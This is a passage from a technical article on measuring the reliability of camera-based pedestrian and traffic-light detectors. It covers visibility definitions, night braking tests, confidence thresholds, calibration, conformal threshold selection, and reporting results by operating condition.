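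When visibility is judged from camera images, a poor camera may raise the detection rate. People recognise fewer pedestrians in its dark, blurred images, so the denominator shrinks. A minimum size in pixels has the same problem, since pedestrians span fewer pixels in a lower-resolution image. Testers can avoid this by defining visibility by conditions on the street, with distances in metres, light in lux and an unobstructed line from the camera's position to the person.

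When a definition is vague, labellers disagree about how to apply it. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) suggests using statistics on this disagreement to measure how much people's interpretations of a concept differ. If half the labellers count a half-hidden pedestrian as visible and half don't, two honest testers could report different detection rates for the same detector.

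### Three difficult pedestrians

The definitions so far rely on the visible share of the pedestrian, the pedestrian's height in pixels or human recognition. A fourth could require a minimum amount of light on the pedestrian or a minimum contrast with the background. Three kinds of pedestrian that a car will meet count as visible under some of these definitions but not others.

| Definition of visible | Dark clothes on an unlit road at night | Stepping out from behind a van | Reflective clothing at night |
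|---|---|---|---|
| Visible share of at least 0.65 | Counts | Counts once about two-thirds of the body has emerged | Counts |
| At least 50 pixels high | Counts if near enough | Counts even while mostly hidden, because the full-body box includes the hidden part | Counts if near enough |
| Enough light or contrast | Probably doesn't count | Depends on the light, not on the van | Counts |
| A human can see it | Depends on the person's eyesight, time and headlights | Counts once an observer can recognise a person | Counts in most cases |

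Definitions based on lighting and on human vision may both exclude pedestrians in dark clothes. These pedestrians are too important to leave out without comment, because nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness, according to *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025). A definition based on human vision would also excuse a system's failure to detect someone whom the car's radar or an infrared camera could have found. It works better as a minimum standard than as a limit on what the system should detect.

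The visibility of the pedestrian behind the van changes during a single encounter. Someone half a metre wide who walks at 5 km/h needs about 0.23 seconds to emerge by 65%. In that time, a camera taking 30 images a second records seven images, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 3 metres. A rate per image on the reasonable subset excludes those seven images. A rate per encounter includes the person, but the testers have to state whether the encounter starts when the first part of the body appears or when the rule first classes the person as visible. If they choose the later start, the time in between is not counted against the car.

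In braking tests, some cars fail to respond to pedestrians in reflective clothing, who are visible in any ordinary sense and should be the easiest of the three to see. Reflective strips on the limbs and joints help drivers recognise a person by the way the strips move. A test with still pictures, like that of Hu and colleagues, could not measure this benefit.

### Braking tests with reflective clothing

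Kidd and Spivey work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They tested three 2023 cars, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, each of which uses at least one camera to detect pedestrians. At night, each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and joints. The light at the crosswalk averaged 0, 10 or 20 lux. The US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux.

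The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda hit it in 84% of its trials, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. These percentages depend partly on the test plan, because the researchers stopped repeating a condition once its result seemed clear.

The Honda did not slow down in any trial when the dummy wore the reflective jacket or the strips. It did slow for the same dummy in plain black or white when street lighting was on. The Mazda did not slow for the strips at any light level. Its speed reduction for black clothing was 30% without street lighting and 84% at 20 lux. For the reflective jacket, the reductions were 53% and 62%, so the jacket helped in the dark but was worse than plain black at 20 lux. The Subaru stopped in time in every trial except one in which the dummy wore the strips.

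Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered the strips as separate pieces instead of a human shape, but the experiment did not test this explanation. The researchers did no statistical tests because they used only three cars.

Buyers would not have learned about the Honda's problem from its official rating. Before 2024, IIHS had rated the CR-V "advanced" for pedestrian braking at night, according to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2025). The dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so the rating was evidence about pedestrians in those clothes and did not carry over to a jacket that people buy to be seen.

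AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports similar tests by the American motorists' association. Four cars approached a crossing adult dummy at 40 km/h, five times in each condition. At night, they had only their low-beam headlights and no street lighting. The dummy wore either its standard clothes or ANSI Class 3 clothing, the fluorescent and reflective outfit of American road workers. The table shows how often each car avoided the dummy at night:

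| Car | Standard clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The total improves slightly with high-visibility clothing, but in all five of its night runs with that clothing, the Honda gave no warning, did not brake and hit the dummy at full speed. By day, it had avoided the dummy in all ten runs, whatever the clothing.

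Five runs with each type of clothing is a small sample. If clothing made no difference to the Honda, both of its successes in ten night runs would fall among the five with standard clothing about 22% of the time. The result is more credible alongside the IIHS tests, in which a different Honda also failed to respond to a pedestrian in reflective clothing. The Malibu's improvement from one success to three has no such support and could easily be due to chance.

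Both sets of tests measured how the whole car behaved. With standard clothing at night, the Malibu warned its driver and braked in four of five runs but avoided the dummy in only one, so most of its failures were late or weak responses to a dummy it had detected. The Honda's complete failure to respond looks more like a failure of perception, though this cannot be confirmed from outside the car.

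### When a visibility condition is acceptable

A visibility condition can exclude the most dangerous cases from a safety claim. In the 10,000-pedestrian example, 97% of the misses were outside the claim, and the carmaker could truthfully advertise a 99.9% detection rate. Human drivers are also likely to miss people who are half hidden, badly lit or oddly dressed, so a car that misses the same people offers the least help in the cases where help would be most valuable.

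Dropping the visibility condition would not solve the problem, because no camera can detect someone who is completely behind a wall, and a rate that included such people would depend mainly on how many of them the testers counted. A claim about visible pedestrians is legitimate if the definition of "visible" does not depend on whether the detector succeeded, and if the carmaker counts the excluded people and covers them with another measure.

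Testers can easily break the first requirement without meaning to. Suppose that a detector finds 960 of 1,000 pedestrians, a rate of 96%. A reviewer decides that 30 of the 40 missed people were "not really visible" and removes them, which raises the rate to 960 of 970, or 99%. If the reviewer had applied the same standard to the 960 people the detector found, perhaps another 170 would have been removed. The rate would still have been about 99% (790 of 800), but the report would also have shown that the detector found 85% of the 200 excluded people. Instead, it shows only 30 excluded people, all of them missed, which makes them look impossible to detect. To prevent this, the carmaker should set the rule before the test, and people who have not seen the detector's output should apply it to every pedestrian.

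The other measure depends on why people are outside the count. For partly hidden pedestrians, testers can report a separate detection rate, as CityPersons does with its heavy subset, preferably broken down by distance. For someone who steps out from behind a van, testers can measure how long the car takes to brake after the person appears, and the carmaker can limit the car's speed past parked vehicles. With the friction and processing time that Feifel and colleagues assume, a car stops in about 15 metres from 30 km/h and about 7.5 metres from 20 km/h. For people in dark clothes on unlit roads, the carmaker can test at 0 lux and publish the result, or exclude such roads from the ODD and prevent the car from driving itself there.

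Clothing is a poor reason to exclude a pedestrian, since carmakers can't control what pedestrians wear. Czarnecki and Salay recommend that the specification for a pedestrian detector cover variations in clothing, light and occlusion, as well as the range at which detection must work. A carmaker who followed this advice would test the detector on pedestrians wearing the reflective jacket before selling the car, and any failure would count against the 99.9%.

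## What the confidence threshold fixes

The invented claim that a product "detects 96% of traffic lights at a confidence threshold of 0.5" includes a threshold but no false-positive rate. Suppose that the supplier tested the detector on 4,000 images containing 1,000 labelled lights. The testers ran it once, saved every box with its score, and counted the results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Lights found | Lights missed | False positives | Detection rate | Precision | False positives per image |
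|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 985 | 15 | 120 | 98.5% | 985/1,105 = 89.1% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 960 | 40 | 30 | 96.0% | 960/990 = 97.0% | 0.0075 |
| 0.8 | 890 | 110 | 4 | 89.0% | 890/894 = 99.6% | 0.001 |

Raising the threshold only removes boxes, and some of those boxes mark real lights. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 26 false positives, but also the detections of 70 real lights.

All three rows describe the same detector, so the supplier could truthfully advertise 98.5%, 96% or 89%. A rival with a worse detector could probably match the 96% by lowering its threshold and accepting more false positives. A detection rate is therefore incomplete without its threshold and the false-positive rate at that threshold. A detector's operating point is the threshold at which it runs, together with the resulting miss rate and false-positive rate.

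Precision is a poor substitute for the false-positive rate because it depends on how many lights the test images contain. If the testers added 4,000 images of roads without lights, and false positives were equally common in them, the false-positive count at a threshold of 0.5 would double to 60. Precision would fall from 97.0% to 94.1%, although the detector had not changed. A rate per image, per kilometre or per hour avoids this problem. At 30 images a second, 0.0075 false positives per image is about one every 4.4 seconds. Downstream software can discard boxes that appear in only one image, but some false positives last longer.

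### The cost of a false positive

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST (2026) point out in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* that false positives can make a car brake needlessly. A car that detects a nonexistent red light on an open road may stop there, and the driver behind may not expect it. Missing a real red light is usually worse, because the car can drive into crossing traffic. But Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) note in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that a miss leaves no trace while the car is running. Passengers complain about needless braking, but a miss that causes no harm may go unnoticed, which could easily tempt developers to set the confidence threshold too high.

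Taylor and colleagues reduce the choice to one number, λ, the number of false alarms that a user would accept to avoid one miss. The best threshold is the one with the lowest total cost:

cost = λ × misses + false positives

In the traffic-light test, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 finds 70 more lights and adds 26 false positives, or about 0.37 per extra light. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 finds 25 more lights and adds 90 false positives, or 3.6 per extra light. Of the three thresholds, 0.5 is therefore best if λ is between 0.37 and 3.6, and 0.3 is best if λ is higher. Someone who considers a missed light ten times as bad as a false one (λ = 10) should run this detector at 0.3.

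If each box came with a true probability p of being real, the rule would be even simpler. Keeping the box adds 1 − p false alarms on average, and discarding it adds the equivalent of λp false alarms. The box is worth keeping if p is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is about 9% when λ is 10, so a car designed to be cautious should respond to many boxes that are probably wrong.

Vassilev and colleagues also say that no single threshold suits every machine, and that a fast car needs a much higher one than a warehouse robot. In their test, a car passes if the average score of several detectors for a stop sign reaches a set level while the car still has room to stop. Raising that level makes the test stricter, which is reasonable for a fast car. But if engineers raised the threshold of the car's own detector for the same reason, the car would miss more stop signs.

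### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean 90%

The rule with λ works only if the scores are calibrated. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that a detector can be overconfident or underconfident. It is overconfident if, for example, only 70% of its detections with a score of 0.8 are correct.

The usual measure of calibration is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) used in early work on the subject. An evaluation program sorts the detections into bins by score. In each bin, it compares the average score with the precision. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

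D-ECE = Σ (detections in bin / all detections) × |average score in bin − precision in bin|

Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes. In one bin, 600 boxes have an average score of 0.9, and 480 (80%) are correct. In another, 400 boxes have an average score of 0.6, and 260 (65%) are correct. The D-ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%. The detector is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but this cannot be seen from the D-ECE alone.

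Detectors are often poorly calibrated. *Beyond Classification* (2023) found that modern detectors are "intrinsically miscalibrated" and that two with the same average precision on medium-sized objects differed in calibration. The processing steps after the neural network can also cause miscalibration. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that in Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, the network's scores for objects were too low and later processing made them too high.

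A low D-ECE is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because it covers only the boxes that the detector produced and ignores missed pedestrians. A detector that finds only one pedestrian in three can still be perfectly calibrated. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) lists the neglect of misses and the sensitivity to the threshold among Kuzucu and colleagues' criticisms of the standard evaluation. D-ECE also depends on the matching rule, which determines which boxes count as correct.

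One way to recalibrate scores is isotonic regression, which uses labelled images to fit a rising step function that converts each score into the precision measured at that score. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, applied it separately to each class of object, for one camera-based and one lidar-based detector. They fitted the function on 40% of the nuScenes validation data and tested it on the rest. They then repeated the test on data with ten kinds of artificial corruption, each at three levels of severity. The table shows the D-ECE:

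| Scores | Camera, normal data | Camera, corrupted data | Lidar, normal data | Lidar, corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Recalibrated | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |

On corrupted data, the recalibrated scores were still better than the originals, but their error had more than doubled for the camera and nearly quadrupled for the lidar. The step function is based on how often the detector was right on normal data, so it applies the same correction even when the detector is right less often.

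Beemelmanns and colleagues propose adjusting the correction according to how much each detection resembles the training data. On corrupted data, this lowered the error only slightly, to 7.2% and 6.9%. It helped more when they fitted the camera detector's correction in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%.

Calibration doesn't always get worse in unfamiliar conditions. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors, all trained on clear daytime images, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Faster R-CNN's calibration error rose from 20% in clear weather to 28% in rain, and DETR's rose from 44% to 58% at night. The other three detectors, all from the YOLO family, had calibration errors of about 2% or less in every condition.

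One of the three, YOLO11m, nevertheless found only 36% of pedestrians at night, compared with 55% on clear days. The night images come from another dataset, so darkness may not be the only reason. The low calibration error could also be partly an artefact. Detectors often produce many boxes with scores near zero, and almost all of these boxes are wrong, so their scores are well calibrated. If the evaluation includes them, they can keep the average error low even if the scores near 0.5 are badly off.

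### The log-average miss rate and the operating point

Pedestrian benchmarks often avoid the choice of threshold by reporting the log-average miss rate (LAMR), the geometric mean of nine miss rates:

LAMR = exp[(ln MR₁ + ln MR₂ + … + ln MR₉) / 9]

Each MR is the miss rate at one level of false positives per image. The nine levels are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, at about 0.01, 0.018, 0.032, 0.056, 0.1, 0.18, 0.32, 0.56 and 1. For each level, the program uses the confidence threshold that brings the number of false positives per image closest to that level without exceeding it.

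A car runs its detector at one threshold, so this average doesn't describe how the detector behaves. Suppose detector A misses 10% of pedestrians at all nine levels. Detector B misses 40% at the first level, and its miss rate falls by a factor of √2 at each step, reaching 2.5% at the ninth. Both have a LAMR of 10%. B misses a quarter as many pedestrians as A if the car can tolerate one false positive per image, but four times as many if it can tolerate only one per hundred images.

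For each of the 44 detectors they had trained, Feifel and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold at which the detector missed nobody in the foreground, meaning clearly visible people within stopping distance at 30 km/h. As the operating point, they chose the highest threshold that gave the lowest foreground miss rate, considering only thresholds of at least 0.01.

At that minimum, 37 detectors found all 348 people in the foreground and seven missed one person each. Four of the seven were FPN-ResNet-50 detectors, two were CSP-ResNet-50 and one was BGC-HRNet-w32. No MDLA-UP-34 detector missed anyone.

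Detecting everyone meant accepting many false positives. Even the best operating point produced 0.48 ghost detections (false positives unrelated to any pedestrian) per image, or about 14 a second at 30 images a second. No car could brake for all of them, so the software after the detector would have to filter them out without also removing real people.

This best result came from an FPN-ResNet-50, the design with the worst average LAMR on the reasonable subset. Across all detectors, LAMR was unrelated to the number of ghost detections that the operating point required. Feifel and colleagues explain that the detectors' miss rates are similar in the middle of the range and differ most at its ends. An average over the whole range gives little weight to the end that matters most for safety.

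These results are somewhat optimistic, because Feifel and colleagues chose each threshold and counted the misses on the same 348 people. A threshold just low enough to detect everyone in one set of images may well miss someone in the next.

### Why thresholds do not carry over

The operating thresholds also varied greatly between the 11 training runs of each design, which differed only in chance factors such as the random starting values of parts of the network. Feifel and colleagues concluded that engineers must set the threshold for each trained detector individually. If a supplier retrains its traffic-light detector and leaves the threshold at 0.5, the old 96% no longer applies, even if the new version is better on average.

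Different detector designs can also need different thresholds to reach the same miss rate. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, compared two public detectors on the same 4,306 images. Their mAPs were similar, at 74.6% and 77.1%. Each raised an alarm if any box in an image scored above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the first missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the second missed 8.4%. To miss only 5%, the first needed a threshold of about 0.28 and the second about 0.42.

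The effect of a 0.5 confidence threshold also depends on how software combines the boxes. When Sandireddy let several low-scoring boxes in an image add up to a higher score, the first detector's miss rate at 0.5 fell from 17.3% to 7.6%, with no change to the detector.

### Choosing a threshold for a target miss rate

Instead of picking a round number, engineers can start from the miss rate they want and work back to the threshold. Conformal methods do this with a set of labelled calibration data that played no part in training. Sandireddy's version, adapted here to traffic lights, is short. With 999 calibration lights and a target miss rate of 4%, the steps are:

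1. Run the detector and record the score of the best matching box for each light, or zero if there is none.
2. Sort the 999 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the target by the number of lights plus one, which gives 0.04 × 1,000 = 40, and use the 40th lowest score as the threshold.

If a new light resembles the calibration lights, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions among the sorted scores. The chance that it falls below the 40th lowest is therefore at most 40 in 1,000, or 4%. This holds for any detector, however badly calibrated, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

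Sandireddy tested the method by splitting the fire images into random halves 200 times. With a target miss rate of 5%, the average miss rate was just under 5% for both detectors, and false alarms occurred on 1.2% to 3.0% of the images without fire or smoke. The method also met a 1% target, but false alarms rose to between 6.7% and 21.9%. Some fires were so small or distant that the detector drew no box at all, and the threshold had to drop very low to compensate.

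The guarantee applies to the average over possible calibration sets. In Sandireddy's test, the detection rate varied by about one percentage point from split to split, so an engineer with a single calibration set may narrowly fail to meet the target. A stricter version of the method makes this unlikely but requires more data.

The guarantee also covers all the positive images together, not each kind separately. With the 5% target, the detectors found more than 99% of images with both fire and smoke but only about 91% to 92% of those with smoke alone. Similarly, a pedestrian detector could find nearly all adults, miss too many children and still meet its target. Engineers who need a guarantee for children have to calibrate on children separately.

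An image often contains several objects, and objects in the same image share its light and weather, so treating them as separate draws is questionable. Conformal risk control counts by image instead. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, use it to set the threshold, and then to enlarge the boxes and widen the choice of classes. For the miss rate, let Lᵢ be the share of objects that the detector misses in calibration image i. The method picks the highest threshold for which

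(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. The extra 1 stands for the next image, in which the detector might miss everything. The expected share of missed objects in a new image is then at most α. Because of the extra 1, the target cannot be below 1/(n + 1), so 99 calibration images allow a target of 1% at best.

This average over images can differ from an ordinary miss rate. If the detector misses the only light in one image and finds all nine in another, the average share missed is 50%, although it missed only one of the ten lights. Anyone basing a claim on this method should state that the miss rate is an average over images.

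### When the calibration data no longer fit

Conformal methods assume that the calibration data and the new data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. Data drawn at random from the same source satisfy this assumption. An hour of driving in fog violates it, because the car does not encounter a random mixture of the weather in its calibration images.

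Taylor and colleagues tested such cases with the YOLOv8x detector and a target miss rate of 20%. On DAWN, a set of traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector with a single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the target there in 98% of 200 random splits. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false positives per image.

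Darkness was harder to handle. On BDD100K, a large American set of driving images, detectors using a threshold chosen on clear-day images missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Thresholds chosen on night images brought the miss rate back within the 20% target but produced 43 to 117 false positives per image, probably too many for a car to drive with. Even the 20% target is 200 times the 0.1% miss rate implied by the carmaker's claim to detect "99.9% of visible pedestrians".

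No threshold could have come close to meeting that claim, because the detector missed 11% to 18% of the objects even when Taylor and colleagues kept every box that scored at least 0.001. Lowering the threshold recovers only objects that the detector boxed with a low score. Finding objects it never boxed requires a better detector or another sensor.

The λ-based approach also depends on the conditions. Taylor and colleagues used BDD100K images to train a second model that estimates the probability that each box is real. Its estimates were very well calibrated on other BDD100K images. In DAWN's fog, however, 17% of the boxes with estimates near 9%, the cut-off for a λ of 10, were real, so the rule discarded some boxes it should have kept. The team had not yet carried out its main comparison with a single threshold.

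Separate thresholds for each kind of weather also require the car to identify the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate it from camera images, but their software could not reliably detect fog, the condition in which the single threshold had failed.

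## Why the test conditions must be reported

Suppose a pedestrian detector, run at a fixed threshold, detects 99.5% of pedestrians by day and 92% at night. If 90% of the pedestrians in the test set appear in daylight, its overall detection rate is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 92% = 98.75%. If a delivery company installs the detector in vans that encounter only 60% of their pedestrians in daylight, the rate falls to 0.6 × 99.5% + 0.4 × 92% = 96.5%. The miss rate rises from 1.25% to 3.5%, even though the detector has not changed.

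The overall score does not show this. A rival detector that misses 1.25% of pedestrians both by day and at night would also score 98.75% in the test, and would score the same in the vans. A buyer who sees only the two overall scores can't tell which detector will miss nearly three times as many people.

### Weighting each condition by its share of use

The calculation works for any number of conditions, provided that they don't overlap and together cover all use:

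overall miss rate = f₁m₁ + f₂m₂ + … + fₖmₖ

Here fᵢ is the share of use in condition i, and mᵢ is the miss rate in that condition. The shares together form the operational profile, the software engineering term for how often each condition occurs in actual use.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, give a formal version for classifiers, which assign each input to a category. The probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong is

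P(error) = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Op(x) is the probability density of x being the next input. I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the total probability of the inputs on which the classifier fails.

Nobody can check every possible input, so Zhao and colleagues divide the inputs into small cells and replace the integral with a sum over the cells, multiplying each cell's share of use by its error rate. In their worked example, they divide a square of inputs into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They choose cells small enough that all the points in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate each cell's share of use from the density of the existing data, and its error rate by running the classifier on random points inside it. If a cell contains no data, they take the classifier's majority answer as the correct label, so a classifier that is consistently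 wrong there appears to make no errors.

A camera image consists of millions of numbers instead of two, so no grid this fine could cover all images. Conditions such as "rain at night on an unlit road" divide the images into much coarser cells. Engineers can count how often each condition occurs, but the miss rate may vary a great deal within it.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to safety arguments for whole systems, including underwater and ground robots. It treats reliability as dependent on how people use the software, so the same detector can differ in reliability between a daytime school bus and a night taxi.

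The worked example assumes that the data are a random sample from actual use. Zhao and colleagues warn that this may not hold, because developers usually collect balanced training data so that the classifier does well in every category. A test set with equal numbers of day and night images is good for estimating the two miss rates, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the driving happens at night. That has to come from sources such as vehicle logs, traffic counts and weather records.

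The shares are estimates too. If the vans' daylight share could be anything from 50% to 70%, the overall miss rate could be anything from 4.25% (at 50% daylight) to 2.75% (at 70%). The shares can also change after release, for instance if the company adds evening deliveries.

The shares must use the same unit as the miss rate. A miss rate per pedestrian should be weighted by the share of pedestrians met in each condition, which may differ from the share of driving time. The vans might spend 40% of their hours in darkness but meet only 10% of their pedestrians then, because fewer people are out. Weighting by hours would give a miss rate of 3.5% instead of the correct 1.25%.

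### Conditions and units

Reporting separate results for "day", "night" and "rain" is better than reporting a single score, but each label covers a wide range of conditions. The table lists the conditions that most affect a camera-based system and a way to measure each.

| Condition | What to report | What a single word leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Illuminance in lux, measured at the pedestrian | "Night" covers a lit shopping street and an unlit lane |
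| Sun | Height above the horizon and direction relative to the camera, in degrees | A low sun behind the car lights the scene, while a low sun ahead can dazzle the camera |
| Rain | Millimetres per hour | "Rain" covers drizzle and a cloudburst |
| Fog | Visibility distance in metres | For a car that needs 50 metres to stop, visibility of 40 metres is far worse than visibility of 300 |
| Road | Type, surface and street lighting | An "urban road" may or may not have parked cars that hide pedestrians |
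| Speed | Kilometres per hour | A faster car needs more distance to stop, and its images may be more blurred |
| Sensors | Model and software version, and whether the lens is clean, wet, dirty or damaged | A test with a clean lens doesn't cover a muddy one |

The international standard ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883 offer a common vocabulary for listing test conditions. Both are taxonomies for describing an operational design domain (ODD). They sort its conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the car's own speed). Using the same headings for the test report and the ODD makes gaps easy to find, because every condition the ODD permits should have a test result next to it.

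An operational design domain (ODD) does not include the share of driving done in each condition. Two operators may both permit driving "by day and at night, in dry weather and rain", while one drives mostly in Arizona and the other mostly in Scotland, where rain is more frequent. Each operator needs its own operational profile, which gives these shares, to calculate an overall miss rate.

### Official braking tests

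Official tests usually fix the conditions in advance. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued FMVSS 127, a standard for automatic emergency braking. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, new cars and light trucks must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian. UN Regulation 152, which many other countries apply, and the consumer programme Euro NCAP also prescribe speeds and lighting for their pedestrian tests.

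Different laboratories can compare their results if the test conditions are fixed and the tolerances are tight. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that enters a test at 46 mph instead of 45 needs about 4.5% more distance to brake. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that NHTSA's latest proposal for the rule clarifies the permitted tolerances for test speeds.

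The same proposal, issued by NHTSA on 24 November 2026, would move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, as CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. In support of the delay, NHTSA cited preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which braking systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. An overall pass rate dominated by slow daytime runs could have hidden both weaknesses.

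A pass in an official test is evidence of how a car performs under that test's conditions. It does not provide a miss rate for ordinary use, because the test designers chose the conditions to be demanding and repeatable rather than to match how often they occur. For example, a pass in dry daylight and dry darkness is not evidence of how the car performs in rain.

False positives depend on the conditions too. *NHTSA*, from the American truckers' magazine Land Line, describes drivers' complaints to regulators about braking systems that reacted to the shadow of an overpass or to guardrails on a curve. A false-positive test on a straight, open road under an overcast sky would include neither. The false-positive rate therefore needs the same breakdown by condition as the miss rate.

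### Detection distance in rain and darkness

*Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the conditions matter, using a Virginia test track where towers produce artificial rain. A car with a camera approached a red car and a pedestrian dummy in the next lane. The researchers labelled 1,231 images taken from 4 to 250 metres away in four conditions: a clear day, a rainy day, a rainy night, and a rainy night under streetlights.

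Their measure, the perception characteristics distance (PCD), is the greatest distance at which a detector works reliably. For every image, they multiply the predicted box's IoU by its confidence score. This gives a quality value between 0 and 1, which is high only if the detector places the box well and also scores it highly. They then fit a smooth curve to the average quality at each distance. Because the values scatter more at some distances than at others, they estimate the spread separately for different stretches of the approach. Assuming that the values follow a normal distribution around the curve, they calculate the probability that the quality at a given distance x exceeds a threshold q. The PCD is

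PCD = max{x : P(quality at x > q) > p}

where p is the required probability. To compare detectors without choosing q and p, Jiang and colleagues average the PCD over many combinations of the two. The table shows this average for the red car, in metres:

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 | 57 | 4 | 5 |
| Grounding DINO | 93 | 87 | 30 | 34 |
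| YOLOX | 73 | 52 | 24 | 32 |
| DyHead | 71 | 66 | 22 | 37 |
| GLIP | 60 | 43 | 37 | 34 |

Deformable DETR has the longest distance on a clear day but the shortest on a rainy night, while GLIP goes from last to first. Anyone who chose a detector by its clear-day result would have picked Deformable DETR, which almost stops working on a rainy night.

The distances for the pedestrian dummy were much shorter, between 14 and 27 metres on a clear day and between 5 and 24 metres on a rainy night. GLIP's distance was longer on the rainy day (35 metres) than on the clear one (27 metres), although rain is unlikely to help a camera. Surprisingly, all five detectors also did worse with the dummy under streetlights than without them. The dummy wore a plastic poncho to keep it dry, and in pilot tests Jiang and colleagues had noticed a "halo" from the poncho that made the dummy easier to see. Streetlights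 may have weakened that effect, but the experiment did not test this. With one dummy and a few hundred successive images per condition, differences of several metres could also be due to chance.

The large drop at night is harder to dismiss, but its cause is uncertain. None of the four conditions was a clear night, so the results cannot separate the effect of darkness from the effect of rain in darkness. The rain is also poorly documented. The paper's main text gives a rate of 64 mm per hour, while the supplement describes two nominal rates of 20 and 40, so a laboratory repeating the test would not know which to use.

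PCD suits a safety claim because an engineer can compare it with the car's stopping distance. For that purpose, it is better to choose q and p than to average over them. Jiang and colleagues suggest low values of both, around 0.1 to 0.3, for emergency braking. A low q is reasonable because a car should respond to weak evidence of a pedestrian, but a low p is harder to defend. With p = 0.3, the detector may fall short of q in almost 70% of images at the stated distance. The formula also doesn't require the detector to be reliable at every shorter distance, so a detector that fails at 30 metres and recovers at 60 could have a PCD of 60 metres. The researchers applied no confidence threshold and always took the highest-scoring box, so the distances have no accompanying false-positive rate.

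### Weather and a half-hidden stop sign

A simulator makes it possible to test many more combinations of conditions. In the stop-sign test by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST, a car approaches the sign at 30 mph, and five detectors must reach an average score of 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance of 25.55 metres. The researchers varied cloud, rain, fog, the sun's height and the sun's direction, with three levels of each, and combined them with four degrees of occlusion of the sign, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. They then ran another 1,056 with more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction. Of the weather settings, fog density and the sun's height had the greatest effect.

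The individual cases show how conditions combine. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, the average score reached 0.75 only at about 13.5 metres, even on a clear day. With the same ambulance, the distance fell to about 12.5 metres on a rainy night and to 11 to 12 metres on a cloudy, wet and foggy night. In these cases the ambulance alone was enough to make the car fail, and the weather shortened the distance by only another metre or two.

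Fog made a much greater difference when the sign was in full view but its colour, texture and contrast were altered. At the stopping distance, the average score for this sign was about 0.40 in clear weather with a high sun, and about 0.02 in dense fog with a low sun. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such effects occur. They do suggest that subtracting a fixed number from a clear-weather score can't account for fog, because its effect depends on the rest of the scene.

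Several features of the study limit how far its results apply to real roads. The simulator sets fog and rain as percentages, and no visibility distance in metres is given for a fog density of 71%. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated weather is simplified and that the simulated camera has no motion blur. In a scenario they describe as having severe glare, the sun is placed 10 degrees below the horizon, where a real sun could not dazzle a camera.

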